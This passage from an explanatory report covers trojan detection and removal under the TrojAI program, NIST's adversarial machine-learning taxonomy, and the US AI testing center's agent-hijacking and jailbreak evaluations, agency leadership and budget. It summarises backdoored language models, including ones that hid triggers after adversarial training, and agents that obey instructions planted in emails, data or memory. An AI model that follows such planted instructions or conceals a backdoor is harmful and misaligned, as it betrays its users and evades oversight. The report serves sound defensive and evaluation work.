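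BAIT scored a perfect 1.0 in the April 2024 round, as did detectors from three other teams. But the test set had only 12 models, and their trojans were easy to spot. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer." A model trained on it would complete the phrase whenever it was given the first word, which few clean models would do. The test teams later switched to trojans without a fixed response, such as the advertisements. These are presumably harder for BAIT to detect because the wording of the ad changes with the question.

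The original test models also had very reliable triggers. NIST accepted a trojaned model for that round only if each trigger's attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the intended behavior, was above 95 percent. An attacker may not need such reliability, because a trigger that works one time in three can still do a lot of damage if thousands of people use the model.

Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute therefore tried the four detectors with perfect scores on the official test on 12 rejected models, whose triggers all fell short of the 95 percent mark. The scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise score, but the result shows that a detector that is perfect on the official test can fail against a slightly different attacker.

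Detectors held up much better in a similar experiment on smaller question-answering models. The official round required triggers to score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Even so, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. The researchers did not establish why the results of the two experiments differed, but some of the language-model detectors may have depended on the near-certain responses that a highly reliable trojan produces.

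### False alarms and overfitting

Clean models can have weaknesses that resemble trojans, which the program called natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. More seriously, a model for aerial photographs might learn to associate soccer fields with schools. An enemy who noticed this could disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it, without tampering with the model.

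Natural trojans are shortcuts in a model that nobody planted, and they led to false alarms because trigger inversion can find them. To see how serious the problem was, the test teams searched image classifiers for small patches that would force mistakes. The patches they found in clean models were generally less reliable than planted triggers, so the teams concluded that natural trojans had not distorted the program's scores.

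The teams also noticed that the clean models most often mistaken for trojaned ones tended to have had more adversarial training, the defense that GARD took as its starting point. The pattern did not hold in every round, and the teams did not prove that the training caused the errors. If it did, protecting a model against deceptive inputs could make a trojan detector more likely to flag it by mistake.

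Overfitting was a more persistent problem. NIST ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. A detector from Arm and UC San Diego did well in its own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Some teams improved, and one that included Purdue produced detectors that worked on a wider range of models with each new round. NIST found no sign in this study that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set, since scores on the holdout models were about as good as scores on that set.

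Hidden tests can prevent one kind of cheating, but they do not show that a detector will work elsewhere. NIST cautioned in *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, that a score applied only to the dataset it was earned on and did not indicate a detector's general quality. The program later gave teams fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one trojaned, to push them toward more general methods.

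### Removing a trojan

Throwing away an expensive model because it contains a trojan is wasteful, so in 2024 the program held rounds on removing trojans. NIST scored each attempt by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it eliminated by the share of normal performance it preserved. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 90 to 9 percent and the model's accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, it scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

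SRI's best method for image classifiers, which corrected the signals inside a model as it processed each picture, scored above 0.9. Language models were much harder to repair. The top score on the leaderboard shown in the final report was 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of a sample entry, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another team reduced that rate to 40 percent, but its repaired models scored only 25 percent on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the same as guessing.

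Reese was more positive about distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the original. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, he called it "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. But none of the program's methods can guarantee that a trojan is gone. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training, an ordinary safety method, sometimes taught language models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behavior instead of removing it.

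### What TrojAI left behind

TrojAI left public datasets, open-source testing software and more than 150 publications. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which had no part in the program, used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Still, Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did.

The researchers also ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but detectors that struggle with unfamiliar trojans could have missed some. Reese hoped that an organization would eventually certify AI models before the government buys them, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods.

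By January 2026, Reese and colleagues considered traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest language models. One reason is that a whole topic, such as computer science, can now trigger the hidden behavior instead of a particular phrase, so a search for suspicious words would find little. Grimes and colleagues created this kind of trigger in *Concept-ROT* (2025) by editing a model's weights.

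Some newer defenses examine a model's reasoning while it works. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a language model to explain an answer step by step, then checks whether the explanation supports the answer, since a trojan tends to go straight from trigger to response. PeerGuard (2025) applies the same idea to groups of AI agents, which inspect one another's reasoning. TrojAI researchers had some success with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The probes often worked best in the early and middle layers, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker trained the trojan into the model.

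Attackers can also tamper with an agent's stored memory instead of its model. An attack called MINJA (2025) plants malicious records in that memory through ordinary conversation, and the agent later retrieves and acts on them. Inspecting the model before deployment would not reveal this attack, because the weights never change.

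## NIST's attack taxonomy and the federal AI testing center

NIST ran the hidden tests for TrojAI, but it is mainly a standards agency. DARPA and IARPA mostly fund new methods, while NIST writes shared definitions and develops measurement methods. AI robustness research needs these because laboratories test their defenses against attackers of different strengths, which makes the results hard to compare.

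NIST publishes a taxonomy that gives researchers common names for attacks. Its testing center, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, measures how well leading models resist those attacks.

### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

NIST publishes its attack taxonomy as NIST AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

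Predictive systems, such as spam filters, assign a label or number to their input, while generative systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images or other content. Attackers can target both kinds during training or after deployment.

An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (an attack on availability), make it give wrong answers (integrity), or extract information about the model or its data (privacy). With generative systems, an attacker may also have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions on what the system will produce.

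Capabilities are what an attacker controls, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs. Some attackers can only send queries, and others control a web page or document that a generative model reads while it works. As for knowledge, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to find out how well a defense works in the worst case.

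The table applies these categories to two attacks. The first is the earlier example of the office door that admits anyone in checkered glasses, and here the attacker is an insider. In the second, an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and an AI assistant that reads it forwards private files to the sender.

| | Checkered glasses | Email with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| System | Predictive | Generative |
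| Stage | Training, then deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity | Privacy |
| Capability | Control of training data and of inputs | Control of a document the model reads |
| Knowledge | Gray-box, if the insider knows the model's design but not its final weights | Black-box |
| Name in the taxonomy | Backdoor poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |

The categories help in choosing a defense. Checking the training data might expose the glasses but would do nothing about the email.

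### The 2024 and 2025 editions

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and two researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, wrote the January 2024 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). One researcher from the US AI Safety Institute and another from its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, joined them for the March 2025 edition. The two Robust Intelligence researchers were at Cisco by then.

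The 2025 edition has new sections on benchmarks and on the security of AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as browsing the web or running software. It also gives each type of attack an identifying code. Vassilev said in a presentation that these codes let people refer to attacks precisely and could help companies build products that check compliance.

Another addition covers evasion outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change to each pixel. Much of GARD's effort went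 into defenses against calculated changes, and these defenses may miss the methods some criminals use.

When NIST published the 2025 edition, it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the 2026 update does not seem to have appeared. In early December 2026, NIST's catalog entry for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues listed no successor and still carried a June 2025 note about an index error that NIST intended to fix in a future version. The delay matters most for AI agents, because the 2025 edition described research on their security as still in its early stages.

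### The limits of known defenses

Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about every defense they describe. Like Bruce Draper of GARD, they contrast the field with cryptography, because no one has security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. New attacks have defeated many defenses that once seemed to work. One research team got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke 13 published defenses. Detecting an adversarial example is about as hard as classifying it correctly.

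Three defenses against evasion have held up better: adversarial training, randomized smoothing, and formal verification. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Formal verification mathematically proves facts about a model's output. Adversarial training and smoothing tend to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and formal verification takes too much computing power for many large models.

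These trade-offs make it hard to say which defense is best. If one model is right 90 percent of the time normally and 40 percent under attack, and another is right 80 percent normally and 55 percent under attack, the choice depends on how the buyer will use the model. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to report such trade-offs together and to use standard benchmarks, because results from different papers are now "routinely incomparable."

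Generative models are also vulnerable because they receive the developer's instructions and outside data, such as an email, through the same channel, so an attacker can disguise instructions as data. No current defense fully prevents this. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. For example, a company might let one model read incoming email but allow only a separate model to send email.

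All of this guidance is voluntary. NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, and no law requires a company to use the taxonomy.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. The institute had no regulatory power, so it relied on voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's online wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

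In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In fall 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The administration presents the center as a way to help American companies compete. The mandate in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* makes the center the industry's main point of contact in the government. It also calls for the center to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries and help the United States dominate international standards.

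The center kept much of its security work after the change. It still makes voluntary agreements, tests models and develops guidelines for securing them. It now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and pays more attention to foreign models. Its mandate includes looking for backdoors, the problem TrojAI studied, in the AI systems of US adversaries.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new mission's focus on security vulnerabilities and on the risks of both domestic and foreign models. Its president, Brad Carson, said the challenge for lawmakers was to give the center enough resources and authority.

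### Testing agents with hidden instructions

The center's best-documented robustness test dates from January 2025, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff measured agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in ordinary-looking data lead an agent to take harmful actions.

The staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each trial, the agent encounters data containing an attacker's instructions while doing a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions. The staff added more serious attacks, such as stealing large amounts of data or running an untrusted program.

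The agent used an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. The center and the UK institute then developed new attacks for this model, designing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three settings they weren't designed for.

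A test that used only published attacks, as GARD's rules required, would have made this agent look far safer than it was.

The staff also tested repeated attacks on five harmful tasks. A single attempt worked 57 percent of the time on average, and the average rose to 80 percent when they made 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always work, so the agent must have resisted some attacks very consistently. The average also counts all successes equally regardless of harm, so sending a harmless email to a stranger counts the same as stealing a user's files.

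Newer models have the same weakness as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The center helped design the analysis and received data from the competition to use in its own tests.

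The models faced an average of about 19,000 attempts each, so a single failure is little evidence of how robust a model is. The differences between models are more useful. Some failed much more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more robust. Attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true, so testers can't show that a model is secure by trying attacks developed against a weaker one.

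### Comparing Chinese and American models

In September 2025, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. In simulations, attackers got these agents to send phishing emails, run malware and steal login details. When the center tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

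The ratio of 12 does not show how often the attacks worked, since it could mean 1 percent against 12 percent or 5 percent against 60. The center may also have a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to promote American AI as well as compare it with foreign competitors.

A later assessment gives some reason to trust the center on this point. In July 2026, the center examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST described it as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time of its release. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. But NIST (2026) warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards hold up well against clever prompts.

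### Standards for AI agents

In January 2026, the center asked companies, academics and security researchers how to secure AI agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* covers agents that read hostile data and agents built on poisoned models. It is broader than most research on AI robustness because it also covers models that cause security problems without any attacker, for example by pursuing a goal in a way the developer didn't intend.

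The center also started an agent standards initiative in 2026. NIST says the goal is for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely on their users' behalf and work with other systems. Responses to the January request, which closed in March, will inform voluntary guidelines on agent security.

Under a separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, the center is to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. This is a small step toward the certification that TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, hoped for.

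Some of the center's other recent work deals with misuse. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measure how much a model helps a novice with work that could be useful or dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale built the benchmark under a February 2025 cooperative research agreement. The government chose chemistry, and Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in advance. By law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but cannot pay its partner.

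### Leadership and independence

In April 2026, the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. The official wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

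Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports both views. It also reports that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed.

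The center still publishes some of its work. On November 24, it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks, and asked for comments by February 22, 2027. But guidance on how to run a test is less sensitive than the test's results. If the center keeps its results private, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the White House has influenced those results.

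### Budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, with up to $10 million for the center. The center's British counterpart has about eight times as much money, according to the Associated Press.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House wants to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. The increase would pay for more testing of commercial AI systems, including their cybersecurity and their chemical and biological risks, and for more analysis of Chinese models. Gates and Szakal do not explain why the starting figure is $11.0 million and not $10 million, but the extra million may come from another part of NIST's budget.

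Most of this money pays for government staff and tests. NIST funds some outside research, and one of its grants helped pay for Levine and Feizi's patch defense. But the center works with outsiders mainly by hiring them, hosting them as guest researchers and collaborating with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. With a larger budget, the center could find more weaknesses in commercial models, but this would not replace the university grants that NSF has stopped making.

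The increase would also come while the rest of NIST shrinks. The table excludes projects that individual members of Congress requested.

| | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing center | $11.0 million | $28.0 million | No separate figure |
| NIST laboratory programs | $843.9 million | $729.2 million | $725.4 million |
| NIST total | $1,183.9 million | $854.0 million | $1,025.2 million |

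If the center's money comes out of the laboratory budget, the request would cut NIST's other laboratory work by about 16 percent. The House version gives the laboratories slightly less than the White House requested and uses most of the money it adds to the request to keep a program that helps small manufacturers. As of June 16, 2026, the Senate had not produced its version, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final amount.
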